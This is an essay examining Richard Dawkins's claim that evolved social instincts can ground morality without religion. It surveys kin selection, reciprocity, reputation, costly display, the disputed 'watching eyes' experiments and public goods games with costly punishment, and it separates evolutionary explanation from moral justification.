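# Can Evolved Social Instincts Ground Morality? Dawkins's Case and Its Critics

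## What Dawkins argued and what he denied

Richard Dawkins is a British evolutionary biologist, for many years Oxford's professor of the public understanding of science, and one of the world's best-known atheists. He argues that natural selection favoured kindness, fairness and guilt in human ancestors who lived in small groups, and that nobody needs a God to explain these feelings or to behave well. He makes this argument most fully in *The God Delusion* (Dawkins, 2006), a general attack on religion. According to *Truth, evidence and controversy* (Roberts, 2026), the book has sold more than three million copies and appeared in more than 30 languages. Its critics have mostly complained that Dawkins caricatures faith, that his tone is shrill, and that he puts science in religion's place. But the chapter on morality raises an older philosophical question, whether an account of where moral feelings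 come from can tell anyone what is right, or why they should bother to do it.

The position is meant to ground morality without mysticism, a loose term that in this debate covers a God whose commands make acts right or wrong and a soul that supplies the conscience. Dawkins rejects both. In the discussion after his lecture *Sustainability doesn’t come naturally* (2001) at the Royal Institution in London, an audience member said that people would normally credit both genes and a soul with much of what Dawkins attributed to genes. Dawkins replied that he did not find this a helpful way of looking at the world, and that he was putting it very mildly. Some writers also apply the word mysticism to moral facts that exist outside nature and that no scientific instrument could detect. Philosophers who believe in such facts dislike the label and tend to compare moral truths with mathematical ones,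 which few people consider mystical.

### The biology behind the argument

Natural selection happens wherever individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some variants leave more offspring than others. The variants that help their bearers reproduce become more common without anyone choosing them. Dawkins observes that everybody has ancestors but not everybody has descendants, so every living creature carries genes that were good at reaching the next generation. He describes selection in terms of genes because they persist as copies, while the bodies that carry them die. An animal behaves as if it were working for the future of its genes because it inherited them from ancestors that happened to behave that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains that a gene "for" some behaviour means a gene that makes the behaviour more probable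 to some degree, which leaves plenty of room for upbringing and circumstance.

Helping looks hard to fit into this picture. Biologists call behaviour altruistic when it lowers the actor's expected number of offspring and raises another organism's, whatever the motive, if any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the puzzle with vervet monkeys. A monkey that calls out when it sees a predator warns its companions but draws the predator's attention to itself. A monkey that keeps quiet hears the others' warnings without taking that risk. Silent monkeys should therefore leave more offspring, and calling should die out, but vervets still call. Sterile worker ants are the extreme case, since they have no offspring and spend their lives looking after the queen and her larvae.

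That is biological altruism. Psychological altruism means wanting another's good for its own sake, and either kind can occur without the other. Ants presumably have no intentions, so their self-sacrifice is altruism only in the biologist's sense. A father who sits up all night with a sick daughter because he cannot bear her suffering is a psychological altruist, but because he is protecting his own descendants, he is not a biological altruist by the strict definition. Solving the monkey puzzle therefore does not yet show that selection could produce creatures who care about one another. That requires a further argument linking the behaviour that selection favours to the feeling that drives it.

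The step relies on Ernst Mayr's distinction between ultimate and proximate explanations. An ultimate explanation tells why selection favoured a trait, and a proximate one tells how the trait works in the individual now, through nerves, feelings or decisions. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* describes ultimate explanations as typically answering why-questions and proximate ones as answering how-questions. Dawkins illustrates the difference with sex. The ultimate explanation of sexual desire is procreation, but a couple may know this, and know that the woman is on the pill, and desire each other no less. Their desire is not a disguised wish for children. On his account, pity works in the same way. Its ultimate explanation may lie in some advantage to the genes of people long dead, but someone who pities a crying child now is thinking only of the child.

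Anyone who confuses a behaviour's motive with the reason it evolved will conclude that kindness is a sham. The phrase "selfish gene", which Dawkins made famous, has encouraged this mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that genes have no aims, and that a biologist can tell a selfish-gene story about any trait that evolved by natural selection. Calling a helpful act "really selfish" for that reason would restrict the word "altruistic" to behaviour that could never evolve. Specialists also argue over the distinction. West and colleagues accused some researchers on human cooperation of treating a motive as an explanation of why cooperation evolved, a charge which *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* rejects.

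An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped its bearers reproduce, while a by-product came along with something else. Dawkins illustrates the difference with moths that fly into candles. Many insects hold a straight course at night by keeping a fixed angle to the moon, whose rays arrive parallel. A candle's rays fan out from a point, so a moth that keeps the same angle to them spirals into the flame. The steering rule is the adaptation, and the burning is its by-product under conditions that did not exist when the rule evolved, so there is no use asking how burning benefits the moth. Dawkins offered this only as a possible explanation, and as a warning to Darwinians to check that they are asking about the right thing.

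Researchers disagree about whether morality is an adaptation or a by-product. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, the more common view is that the capacity to judge how people ought to behave is itself an adaptation, perhaps because it helped groups hold together and cooperate. The rival view is that this capacity is a side effect of general intelligence, and that reflective creatures were bound to start making such judgements. Dawkins argues that the urge to help was an adaptation in the ancestral group, and that the kindness city-dwellers show to strangers is a by-product of it, which he calls a "misfiring". He says much less about moral judgement. This matters because the encyclopedia counts sympathy and helpfulness without any judgement about what one ought to do as only proto-morality.

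### From *The Selfish Gene* to *The God Delusion*

Dawkins made his name with *The Selfish Gene* (1976), a popular account of evolution as competition among genes. It described animals as survival machines that genes build to preserve themselves. Dawkins wrote that gene selfishness usually produces selfish individuals, although in special circumstances a gene could do best by fostering "a limited form of altruism". He argued that universal love and concern for the welfare of the species made no evolutionary sense, and that people should try to teach generosity "because we are born selfish".

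Dawkins has since worked hard to correct what readers took from this. He insists that the stress in the title belongs on the word "gene". "Selfish" here means only that a unit survives at the expense of rivals of its own kind, and he thinks that genes qualify as such units because they make copies of themselves, which organisms, groups and species do not. Selfishness in that sense is not a trait of character. He was mortified to read in 2006 that the book was a favourite of Jeff Skilling, chief executive of the fraudulent energy company Enron. In the introduction to the thirtieth-anniversary edition, published that year, he called the sentence about being born selfish misleading, asked readers to delete it in their minds, and explained that in 1976 he had not yet thought clearly about the difference between genes and the bodies that carry them.

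An essay on ProSocial World (2012) quotes the 1976 passages at length and blames Dawkins for the public's confusion. The essay appeared six years after the withdrawal but does not mention it. The essay's better point does not depend on the withdrawn phrase. The essayist imagines a person who can behave either generously or selfishly. Generosity will harm her badly among selfish people but benefit her among generous people who expel cheats. Neither strategy is more natural than the other, so the claim that selfish genes usually make selfish individuals is unwarranted. Dawkins had by then moved some way in this direction. He called the circumstances that favour altruism "special" in 1976 and "not particularly rare" in 2006. The two still disagree about group selection, the idea that traits can spread because some groups survive or grow more than others. The essayist thinks it was powerful in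 human evolution, whereas Dawkins told his 2001 audience that there was no evidence that any form of it drives evolution.

In the sixth chapter of *The God Delusion*, Dawkins applies the biology to people. He covers the origin of morality, the reasons for adopting it, and whether anyone needs religion for that. On the origin of morality, he gives four Darwinian reasons for individuals to be generous to one another: kinship, the repayment of favours, a reputation for kindness, and the display of superiority through gifts that only the strong can give, an idea he takes from the Israeli zoologist Amotz Zahavi. He then argues that early human life suited all four. People lived in villages or, before that, in roving bands like those of baboons. Most members of a band were kin, and each person met the same individuals throughout life. The same conditions would have bred hostility to outsiders,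 and Dawkins lists xenophobic urges beside the altruistic ones.

He states this as fact in the book, but in the lecture five years earlier he called his reconstruction of the ancestral world "guesswork". He noted that the fossil record is limited and that researchers infer some early conditions from human traits, by working out what surroundings would have suited them. An environment inferred from traits cannot then serve as independent evidence of how those traits arose. Stable bands are a reasonable supposition, and Dawkins has other grounds for them in living foragers, but some parts of the case are much stronger than others.

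In the last part of the chapter, Dawkins turns to God. He starts with the crude version of the question "If there is no God, why be good?", which makes goodness a matter of reward and punishment. Being good for those reasons, he says, is "just sucking up". He borrows a dilemma from the American sceptic Michael Shermer. Believers who admit they would rob and murder if there were no God reveal themselves as immoral. Those who say they would still behave decently concede that God is not necessary for decency.

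Dawkins offers little evidence about how people actually behave, and he partly admits this. He retells the psychologist Steven Pinker's memory of the Montreal police strike of October 1969, when, by the end of the day, robbers had hit six banks and looters a hundred shops. The episode makes Dawkins wonder whether he is too optimistic about how people behave without police, but he adds that most people in Montreal presumably believed in God and that this did not stop them. He also quotes figures from Sam Harris, another atheist writer, according to which 76 per cent of the 25 most dangerous American cities are in states that vote Republican, where conservative Christianity is strong. Dawkins grants that correlations are never conclusive, and this one is weaker than most because a city's crime rate cannot show whether the criminals were believers.

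Dawkins then gives the religious side a fairer hearing by imagining an apologist who argues that there is no absolute standard of good and evil without God. Hitler could then claim to be moral by his own standards, and an atheist could only choose to live by different ones. Dawkins replies that even if people did need God for this, it would make God's existence desirable but no more likely. He also discusses Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century philosopher who tried to derive absolute duties from reason alone. He thinks Kant's method works well for lying but is hard to extend to morality in general. His main answer, though, is that "morals do not have to be absolute", since people can judge an act by its consequences, such as whether somebody suffers. In the next chapter he adds that believers choose which parts of scripture to obey, and so rely on personal decision as much as atheists do.

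These replies may embarrass the apologist, but they do not show that we should judge by consequences. Dawkins describes that view and evidently likes it, though he gives no argument for it here, and the four routes could not supply one.

### What he refused to claim

Dawkins himself had made this distinction thirty years earlier, in the opening chapter of *The Selfish Gene*. He wrote that he was describing how things had evolved, not advocating a morality based on evolution. He thought that a society based on the gene's ruthless selfishness would be a very nasty one to live in.

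Dawkins made the point most strongly in the 2001 lecture, which opened a programme on the values a sustainable world would need, run by a small British charity called the Environment Foundation. He argued that natural selection had not built those values into anyone, because it rewards short-term gain. If a population of predators came to spare its prey for the sake of the future, a single greedy mutant would out-eat and out-breed the rest. When a listener asked where evil fitted in, Dawkins said that it hardly needed stressing, since one would expect natural selection to produce selfishness, ruthlessness and aggression. He described himself as a passionate Darwinian about the explanation of life but "a passionate anti-Darwinian" about the values people should live by. He said that a society founded on Darwinian principles was a pretty good definition of the kind he did not want to live in.

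Dawkins uses the word "value" in two ways, which makes parts of the lecture easy to misread. Asked for a definition, he said a value is "something which is maximised". In that sense gene survival is the ultimate value of every animal and plant, and a full stomach or a warm nest is a nearer value that contributes to it. This definition has nothing to do with worth. Dawkins supposes that breeders could produce a race of animals that enjoyed having their skin pierced, and those animals would value injury in this sense. When he recommends sustainability to his audience, he means a goal that deserves their effort, and he recommends it knowing that natural selection works against it. He thinks people can pursue such goals because their large brains allow them to override their genes.

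In the writings and the lecture that make his case, from 1976 to 2006, Dawkins holds that evolution explains moral feelings but does not justify them. He has not always held this position so firmly. He later praised Sam Harris's *The Moral Landscape* (2010), which argues that science can determine values, and he once conceded to an interviewer that a moral belief might be as arbitrary as having five fingers.

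### Explanation, justification and authority

Whether evolved instincts "ground" morality depends on which of three senses of the word is meant. Suppose a woman on a railway platform finds a wallet containing two hundred pounds and a stranger's address, and posts it back.

Guilt at the thought of keeping the money would be a proximate explanation of why she did it, and so would sympathy for the owner. The ultimate explanation, if Dawkins is right, is that her ancestors lived among people they would meet again, and those who dealt honestly with their neighbours left more descendants. Evidence from biology, psychology and anthropology can support or count against such explanations. They concern what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls morality in the empirical sense, meaning the judgements and feelings that people can be observed to have.

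Whether she was right to return the wallet is a separate question. A justification would have to cite something that counts in favour of returning it, perhaps that the money belongs to someone else, or that the owner's loss would be worse than her gain. An ancestral advantage is not a reason of this kind. If it were, it would also justify hostility to outsiders, which Dawkins says the same ancestral life produced. A finder who kept the wallet on seeing a foreign name in it would also be acting on an evolved urge.

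Suppose the man who finds the wallet agrees that morality requires him to return it, but he feels no guilt about keeping it and nobody saw him pick it up. Showing that he still has a reason to return it would show that morality has authority over him. Philosophers call such a reason categorical because it applies to a person whatever that person wants. Evolution may explain why few people are like him, but it doesn't give him a reason to return the wallet. Shermer's dilemma, which Dawkins quotes with approval, doesn't either. Shermer advises the rest of us to steer clear of people who would behave badly if there were no God, which gives us a reason to avoid the man but gives him no reason to return the wallet.

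Dawkins's religious and philosophical critics typically grant, at least for the sake of argument, that selection produced moral feelings, but deny that this makes any moral claim true or binding. Some go further. VoegelinView's *Darwin vs. Morality* presents the argument that a biological basis would abolish morality. On this view, a man who gives to charity with a gun to his head earns no moral credit, so whoever discovers a mechanism that produces apparently moral behaviour has proved that morality does not exist. The comparison is poor because a gunman makes the giver act against his own wishes, whereas the woman's sympathy for the owner is one of her wishes. Genes also only shift the odds of what people do. If having a cause cancelled moral credit, a good upbringing would cancel it too.

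The explanation has its own critics, among them the essayist on group selection, and it also depends partly on philosophy. Philosophers still dispute whether there are moral truths that people can know. If there are, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people may hold some moral beliefs partly because they have grasped those truths, as they grasp truths in physics. Someone might reject slavery because she has seen that human beings have equal dignity. The woman on the platform might have posted the wallet because she worked out that a stranger's loss matters as much as her own. Evolution would then explain her intelligence, and her reasoning would explain the rest. When the biologist Edward O. Wilson wrote in 1998 that brain activity and evolution already explain most known facts about moral behaviour, he was assuming that people do not come to moral beliefs in this way. Dawkins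 claims less. He allows that the ancestral rules of thumb reach modern people only through the filter of literature, custom, law and religion, and he does not try to measure how much the filter changes them.

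## How helping others can pay: kinship, repayment, reputation and display

Dawkins names four ways natural selection can favour helping others, but he only briefly mentions the conditions each one needs. To compare them, suppose one person gives away some food and loses 1 unit, while the person who eats it gains 3, perhaps because he is hungrier. A unit is one expected offspring, or a small fraction of one, so the sums below bear on how common a habit of sharing will become, not on whether anyone ought to share.

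Suppose that people meet at random, and that some always share while others never do. Sharing takes 1 from the giver and gives 3 to the recipient. If half of them share, everyone receives 1.5 on average, but sharers also lose 1, which leaves them with 0.5. Sharers end up 1 behind the others whatever the mix. The mathematical biologist Martin Nowak (2006) points out in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* that selection will therefore remove the sharers, even though a population made up entirely of sharers does best, with 2 each. Sharing can spread only if its benefits tend to go to carriers of the genes that cause it.

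### Kinship

In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when family ties have this effect. In his theory, relatedness is the chance that two individuals share a particular gene because they inherited it from the same ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose a gene makes its bearer share food with a full sibling, and the bearer loses 1 unit while the sibling gains 3. The sibling has a 1/2 chance of carrying the same gene, so the expected gain to the gene is 1.5. This is more than the 1 lost, so the gene becomes more common. With a first cousin the expected gain is only 3/8, so a gene for sharing with cousins on these terms dies out.

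The general condition, known as Hamilton's rule, is that relatedness times benefit must exceed cost. Nowak quotes an earlier joke by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who said he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins. At those numbers, relatedness times benefit exactly equals the cost. Which relatives qualify for help depends on the benefit and the cost. If the same food were worth 10 to the recipient, cousins would qualify. At its original value, grandchildren, with a relatedness of 1/4, fall short when the cost is 1, but a grandmother past childbearing loses much less than that in offspring by giving up food.

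Animals don't calculate relatedness, so kin selection needs some cue that usually picks out relatives, such as sharing a nest or a childhood. It would build attachment to particular individuals, strongest towards one's own children. *Beyond the Sociobiological Dilemma* (Rosas, 2007) draws on the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson to explain why selection would build love rather than a cold interest in having descendants. On this account, a parent who cares about the child for its own sake looks after it in all sorts of circumstances, while a parent who is after some advantage neglects it whenever the advantage lies elsewhere. The loving parent is therefore more reliable and raises more children.

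Kin selection explains less of the helping in ancestral bands than Dawkins implies when he points out that most members were kin. If an act reduces the helper's reproduction by 1 unit and raises the relative's by 3, kin selection favors it only when relatedness is above 1/3. Among ordinary relatives, only parents, children and full siblings are that closely related, so kin selection alone would not lead uncles, nieces and cousins to share on these terms. It would still favor help that takes less from the helper, such as pointing out a snake. The benefit would also be smaller if the relative's extra children grew up to compete for food with the helper's other kin.

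### Repayment

The American biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that help can also evolve between unrelated individuals, provided that the recipient is likely to return it. Researchers usually study this with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two people each decide whether to share food, without knowing the other's choice. If both share, each gains 3 and loses 1, which leaves 2. If neither shares, both get 0. If only one shares, she gets −1 and the other gets 3. Each person does better by 1 by keeping the food, whatever the other does. So two sensible players both keep their food and get 0, though both would have preferred 2.

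Sharing can become the better choice if the same two people may meet again. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments between strategies for the repeated game, and the simplest entry, tit for tat, won both. It shares at the first meeting, then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod and Hamilton applied the result to biology in 1981.

Let *w* be the chance, after each meeting, that there will be another. Someone playing against tit for tat who keeps the food once, then goes back to sharing, gains an extra 1 at that meeting. If they meet again, the tit-for-tat player keeps his food in return, so the cheat gets −1 instead of 2, a loss of 3. Cheating once therefore leaves him worse off on average when 3*w* is greater than 1, or *w* is greater than 1/3. The same condition applies to a player who never shares. He collects 3 once and nothing after that, whereas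 two tit-for-tat players each collect 2 + 2*w* + 2*w*² + …, or 2/(1 − *w*), which exceeds 3 when *w* is greater than 1/3. In general, cheating against tit for tat leaves a player worse off when the chance of meeting again exceeds the cost of sharing divided by the benefit to the recipient.

Members of a small band see each other every day, so their chance of meeting again easily exceeds one third, and Dawkins's case looks strong here. But this condition shows only that sharing can last once it is common. As Dawkins says, always being nasty is stable too, because a lone tit-for-tat player among people who never share loses 1 at every first meeting and gets nothing back. If partners pair up at random and meet ten times on average, tit-for-tat players do better than the rest only once they make up more than about one in eighteen of the population. If partners meet only twice on average, tit-for-tat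 players have to make up more than half. Axelrod and Hamilton suggested that kinship could have supplied the first cluster of tit-for-tat players.

Tit for tat's other weakness is mistakes. If one of two people playing it forgets to share, the other retaliates, and they go on taking turns to injure each other. Their average falls from 2 to 1 per meeting until another mistake restores sharing or makes things worse. According to Nowak, a more forgiving version does better. It always shares after the other player has shared, and sometimes shares even when the other has not, in this example two times out of three. Another strategy, called win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move if it did well and otherwise changes. After a mistake, the injured player shifts to keeping the food, both do badly, and both shift back to sharing. This strategy is better than tit for tat at maintaining cooperation,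 but worse at starting it among people who mostly do not share.

Some animals seem to repay help. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment by Krams and colleagues in which nesting pairs of flycatchers could help drive an owl away from either of two neighbouring pairs, one of which had helped them earlier. Of 32 pairs, 30 attacked the owl near the neighbours that had helped, and the other two stayed at the nest. Dawkins cites vampire bats, which learn which companions repay a meal of regurgitated blood.

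Several of his other examples are not really cases of Trivers's idea. He mentions a man who finds gold under a stone too heavy to lift and shares it with those who help him move it. Everyone gains at once, so nobody has to trust anyone to return a favour later. The same is true of the bee that drinks nectar while pollinating the flower. Curry (2004), in *Morality as Natural History*, a doctoral thesis, classes such cases separately as coordination to mutual advantage, and thinks that evolutionary accounts of ethics have suffered from reducing every kind of cooperation to one or two. The difference affects which feelings to expect, since people who lift a stone together need to agree on when to lift, while people who lend food need gratitude, memory and some way of dealing with cheats.

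### Trivers on gratitude, guilt and anger

Trivers devoted the last part of his 1971 paper to those feelings. He proposed that sympathy prompts people to help, and that it grows with the other person's need, which corresponds to the benefit in the sums above. Gratitude prompts the recipient to repay, and depends on how much the helper gave up and how much good the help did. Moral anger stops a helper from continuing to give to someone who never gives back, and may frighten the cheat into behaving better. Guilt prompts the cheat to make amends before his partner gives up on him. Trivers also listed friendship, trust and a sense of fairness.

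This matches tit for tat fairly closely. Sympathy would prompt the friendly opening move, gratitude the return of a good turn, and anger the retaliation. Guilt adds a way, missing from tit for tat, for someone who slipped to signal the mistake and repair the damage before a feud begins. The match doesn't prove that the feelings evolved for this purpose, but it does explain why a creature that lives by exchanging favours would need several emotions and not just general niceness.

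Trivers thought a clever egoist could not do all this by calculation. He suggested that selection may favour distrust of people who help without feeling generous or guilty, since someone who makes amends only out of self-interest may cheat when cheating is more advantageous. He cited experiments in which people were generous to those who seemed to have helped sincerely and selfish towards those who seemed to have acted for gain. Rosas extends this argument. If people choose partners by judging their motives, sincere people will be chosen over calculating ones and gain more from cooperation over a lifetime. Psychological altruism would then increase a person's number of offspring, so it would not be biological altruism. Trivers had himself said that such models "take the altruism out of altruism", but he was referring to biological altruism.

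Rosas uses this against Dawkins. *The Selfish Gene* presents disinterested altruism as something people can cultivate by rebelling against their genes, and Rosas replies that talk of rebellion makes sense only if selfish genes naturally produce selfish minds. *The God Delusion* is less open to the objection, since it treats pity as an urge as natural as lust. But even there, Dawkins explains only why people do not calculate what is good for their genes. To explain why they do not calculate what is good for themselves, he needs something like Trivers's argument.

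The argument depends on whether people can tell sincerity from a good imitation. The experiments Trivers cited concern perceived motives, so a convincing fake would have earned the same rewards. Rosas answers that an ability to tell the two apart would be pointless if nobody were ever sincere. That is fair, but it assumes that people have this ability and don't just believe they do. In any case, Trivers expected selection to give each person both altruistic and cheating tendencies, along with a complicated psychology for regulating them.

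### Reputation

Repayment requires the same two people to meet again, and often they don't. The evolutionary biologist Richard Alexander argued in 1987 that the return can come from third parties, who help those they know to be helpful. Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund expressed a version of this mathematically in 1998. In the simplest case, everybody shares with everyone except people they know to be mean. Let *q* be the chance of knowing another person's reputation. A sharer in such a population receives 3 and gives up 1, for a net gain of 2. A miser gives up nothing but receives 3 only from those who have not heard about him, an average of 3(1 − *q*). Sharing does better when 2 is greater than 3(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* is greater than 1/3. As before, the threshold is the amount the sharer gives up divided by the amount the recipient gains, but it now applies to the chance of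 knowing someone's reputation instead of the chance of meeting him again.

Nowak compares repayment between two people to barter and reputation to money, because a good name earned by helping one person can bring help from another. Gossip makes this possible on a large scale. Dawkins gives the example of a man who fails to buy his round at the pub and becomes known as a tightwad even to people who have never drunk with him. Reputation does not strictly require language. In an experiment Dawkins reports in a footnote, large fish chose small cleaner wrasse they had seen cleaning other fish diligently over those they had seen neglecting the job.

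If helping evolved because it improves the helper's reputation, we would expect people to feel pride and shame and to take a keen interest in other people's business. This explanation also comes closest to morality in the ordinary sense, because people keep track of conduct that did not affect them. Alexander accepted that the concept of morality implies self-sacrifice, though not in every moral act, but as Rosas reads him, he took moral behaviour to be a means to the individual's own benefit. That conclusion does not follow from the evolutionary calculation, which includes numbers of offspring but not motives. If onlookers prefer sincere people, as Trivers supposed, then sincere people also benefit from a good reputation.

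In practice, a refusal is ambiguous. A woman who declines to share with a known miser is doing what the strategy requires, but someone who sees only the refusal will take her for a miser. To judge her correctly, onlookers must also know about the miser, and perhaps about whoever gave him his bad name. The demands on memory and honest gossip grow quickly. Nowak thinks that only humans practise reputation-based cooperation in its full complexity, and that it helped drive the evolution of their intelligence. Where people move about, or lie about their enemies, *q* can easily fall below the threshold.

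### Display

Zahavi's explanation differs because it does not depend on the benefit of 3. He studied Arabian babblers, small brown birds that live in groups. Dominant babblers feed subordinate ones, and birds seem to compete for the dangerous job of sentinel, sitting on a high branch to watch for hawks. When a subordinate offers food to a dominant bird, the dominant bird violently rebuffs it, which would be odd if the food were simply a favour. Zahavi concluded that giving advertises superiority, and that the advertisement is believable because inferior birds cannot manage it.

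Suppose that giving food away does 1 unit of harm to a strong individual and 4 to a weak one, which has little to spare, and that a reputation for strength brings 2 units of benefit through mates or allies. The strong individual gains 1 by giving, while the weak one would lose 2. Only the strong give, so onlookers can safely infer strength from a gift. This works only if the benefit of the display is greater than the harm to the able and less than the harm to everyone else. If giving harmed the weak as little as the strong, the weak would give too, and a gift would no longer be evidence of strength. Dawkins credits the theorist Alan Grafen with the models that convinced biologists of this idea after years of neglect, and he compares the babblers to chieftains of the Pacific north-west who tried to outdo each other in ruinous feasts.

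Display is the shakiest of the four as an account of kindness. The babbler observations come from Zahavi and his colleagues, and Dawkins writes "if Zahavi is right". More importantly, an advertisement of strength needs only to be wasteful. Burning the food in public would prove strength just as well as giving it away, so the theory has to add some reason for the waste to take a helpful form. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, quoted by Curry, adds that ancestral men and women preferred kind and generous partners, so generosity advertised character as well as strength. That may be right, but then the explanation depends heavily on the preference for kindness, which itself needs explaining, perhaps because kind partners make better parents. On its own, display would produce pride and a taste for being admired, but it gives the donor no reason to care whether the gift does any good.

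### The honesty box

Reputation and display both depend on an audience. If selection has made people sensitive to being watched, they might respond even to a false sign of it, much as Dawkins's moths respond to a candle. Melissa Bateson, a former pupil of Dawkins, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts tested this at Newcastle University in 2006. Staff in a university coffee room paid for their drinks through an honesty box. The researchers decorated the price list with flowers in some weeks and a pair of staring eyes in others. People paid 2.76 times as much in the weeks with eyes, according to a statement by Bateson in Medical News Today.

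Dawkins later took this to support the idea that someone who sincerely believes God is watching will behave better. Christianity Today's *Atheist Fears the Removal of Religion* quotes him telling *The Times* that people who stop believing in a "divine spy camera in the sky" may feel free to do bad things. He found this plausible but hated the idea, and said he would like to believe he was honest "whether anyone is watching or not". His view is consistent with his earlier scorn for goodness under surveillance, which was about how much credit people deserve rather than how they behave. But it relies heavily on the effect of a picture of eyes in one coffee room.

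Later results were mixed and then mostly negative. Raihani and Bshary (2012), in *A positive effect of flowers rather than eye images*, ran an online version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money with another who has no say. Players who saw eyes gave less than those who saw flowers and no more than those who saw other control images. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* reports a similar lack of effect on gifts to charity. *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*, by Northover, Pedersen and colleagues, pooled the available studies in two meta-analyses. According to the British Psychological Society, images of eyes had an effect of 0.03 on the amount given, across 26 experiments with 2,700 participants, and of 0.13 on whether people gave anything, across 27 experiments with nearly 20,000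 participants. Neither effect differed reliably from zero.

Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021), in *No effect of 'watching eyes'*, registered their predictions in advance and tested 355 Canadian students, each of whom could split ten dollars with another student. Some decided anonymously in front of a blank screen and some anonymously in front of stylised eyes. Others wore a numbered lanyard and knew that a board would show everyone what each number had given. Neither the eyes nor the board increased giving. The eyes did not make students feel more observed, so that result doesn't show whether feeling observed increases giving. The board result is harder for the theory to explain, because those students did feel more observed and still gave no more. But this is one study with small stakes, and earlier experiments have repeatedly found that people give more when others will learn of their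 choice.

Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, accepts that the effect has proved fragile and short-lived in economic games, where researchers first reported it. He objects that the meta-analysis, by design, left out studies like the one in the coffee room, and that more laboratory games will not settle whether eyes work in places like that. He has a point, because the honesty box measured something closer to petty theft than to a refusal to give, and the evidence is better for that kind of behaviour. *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?* (2019) combined 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and found 35 per cent less antisocial behaviour where there were images of eyes. However, any bias in which experiments researchers chose to publish would skew that average, and psychologists who reanalysed the honesty-box data and tried to repeat the study did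 not find clear support for the effect.

So the picture of eyes is poor evidence for a built-in concern with reputation, and some writers have relied on it too heavily. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* infers from the honesty box that a printed picture of eyes must trigger "unconscious hard-wired reactions", and supports this with studies of how the brain responds to eyes. Those studies show that people notice eyes, but not that people are born caring what others think of them. If the effect is false, the theory of indirect reciprocity is only slightly weakened, because its condition concerns real knowledge of real conduct, while Dawkins's worry about the spy camera is weakened more.

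### Judging strangers and acting unseen

Other biologists draw up the list differently. Nowak leaves out display and adds group selection, which Dawkins rejects, and network reciprocity, in which helpers prosper by clustering together. Network reciprocity works only if the benefit divided by the cost exceeds the average number of neighbours, so in the present example people must have fewer than three neighbours on average. Curry adds settling disputes without a fight and respecting property, both of which he finds in other species. These additions explain more kinds of good conduct, but two things remain hard to explain.

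Kinship, repayment, reputation and display do not easily explain why people judge how strangers treat each other. Suppose a woman reads that a landlord in a distant country has cheated a tenant, and is indignant. She is not related to either man and will never deal with them, so neither kinship nor repayment explains her reaction, and the landlord's reputation is of no use to her. Calling him a scoundrel may advertise her own honesty to her friends, but that does not so easily explain why she thinks it when she is alone. If she is serious, she must also think that her own brother would be a scoundrel if he did the same, whereas the feelings that the four routes produce vary with who is related to whom, who may be useful later, and who is looking. Northover, Pedersen and colleagues ran four experiments to see whether images of eyes affect moral judgement and found no evidence that they do.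 The images may not make people feel watched, however, so the result is little evidence either way about whether being watched affects moral judgement.

Evolutionary accounts also have to explain why people act well when nobody will know. If *q* is zero and two unrelated people will never meet again, the one who shares always loses by it. Yet National Geographic's *How Big Brother keeps us honest* notes that the staff at Newcastle paid something even under the picture of flowers, and the woman in the earlier example posted the wallet back when she could have kept the money. The best evolutionary answer is that people in a small band could seldom be sure of keeping a secret. If keeping someone else's property gains 1 and exposure loses 10 in friends and partners, honesty does better whenever the risk of exposure is above one in ten. A settled habit of honesty may also do better than working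 out the odds each time and sometimes getting them wrong. Trivers's reliability argument supports the same conclusion, since a person who really cares about the owner still cares when the platform is empty. Both arguments could explain any unease the woman felt about keeping the wallet, but they don't cover the possibility that she felt none, was certain that nobody would find out, and sent it back because she had concluded that the money was not hers.

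## Why people care about fairness and punish cheats

Kinship, repayment, reputation and display each explain why one person might help another. Members of an ancestral band also had to work together, such as when driving game or defending a camp, and everybody gained whether or not they had done their share. Tit for tat is little use here. *When Punishment Pays* points out that in a larger group nobody can withhold effort to retaliate against one shirker without also hurting those who did their part. People instead get angry with shirkers, shame them and sometimes hit them, often when the shirker has cheated somebody else.

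### A game with a shared pot

In 2002 the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published the best-known experiment on punishing cheats. They used a public goods game, in which players choose how much to pay into a pot that the experimenter enlarges and shares equally. Each of four players starts with 20 units of money, and every unit paid in returns 0.4 to each player, or 1.6 to the group. If all four pay in everything, each ends with 32. If one pays nothing and the others pay in everything, the three contributors end with 24 and the cheat with 44, because he keeps his own 20 and still gets 24 from the pot. A player gains 0.6 on each unit held back, whatever the others do, so four players who care only about their own earnings will pay in nothing and finish with 20 each.

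In the second version of the game, players see what the others paid in and can pay to fine them. Each unit a punisher spends removes 3 from the other player, and the experimenter keeps the money. If the three contributors spend 2 each, the cheat loses 18 and drops from 44 to 26. That is less than the 32 he would have had by paying in, so a player who expects the fines does better to contribute. But each punisher also drops from 24 to 22.

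Hetzer and Sornette (2013), in *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment*, describe an experiment in which experimenters anonymously regrouped undergraduates in Zurich after every round. Each of the 240 players played six rounds with fines and six without. Sigmund explains in *Punish or perish* that the regrouping matters because the players knew they would never meet anyone twice, so if a fine turned a cheat into a contributor, only strangers would benefit.

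Fehr and Gächter found that 84 per cent of players fined somebody at least once, and 34 per cent did so more than five times in six rounds. In roughly three quarters of cases, an above-average contributor fined a below-average one. In the last round without fines, 59 per cent of players contributed nothing, while in the last round with fines, 78 per cent contributed at least 15 of their 20 units. Sigmund writes that contributions rise to almost 100 per cent under punishment, but that is too high for this experiment, since only 39 per cent of players contributed all 20 units in the last round with fines.

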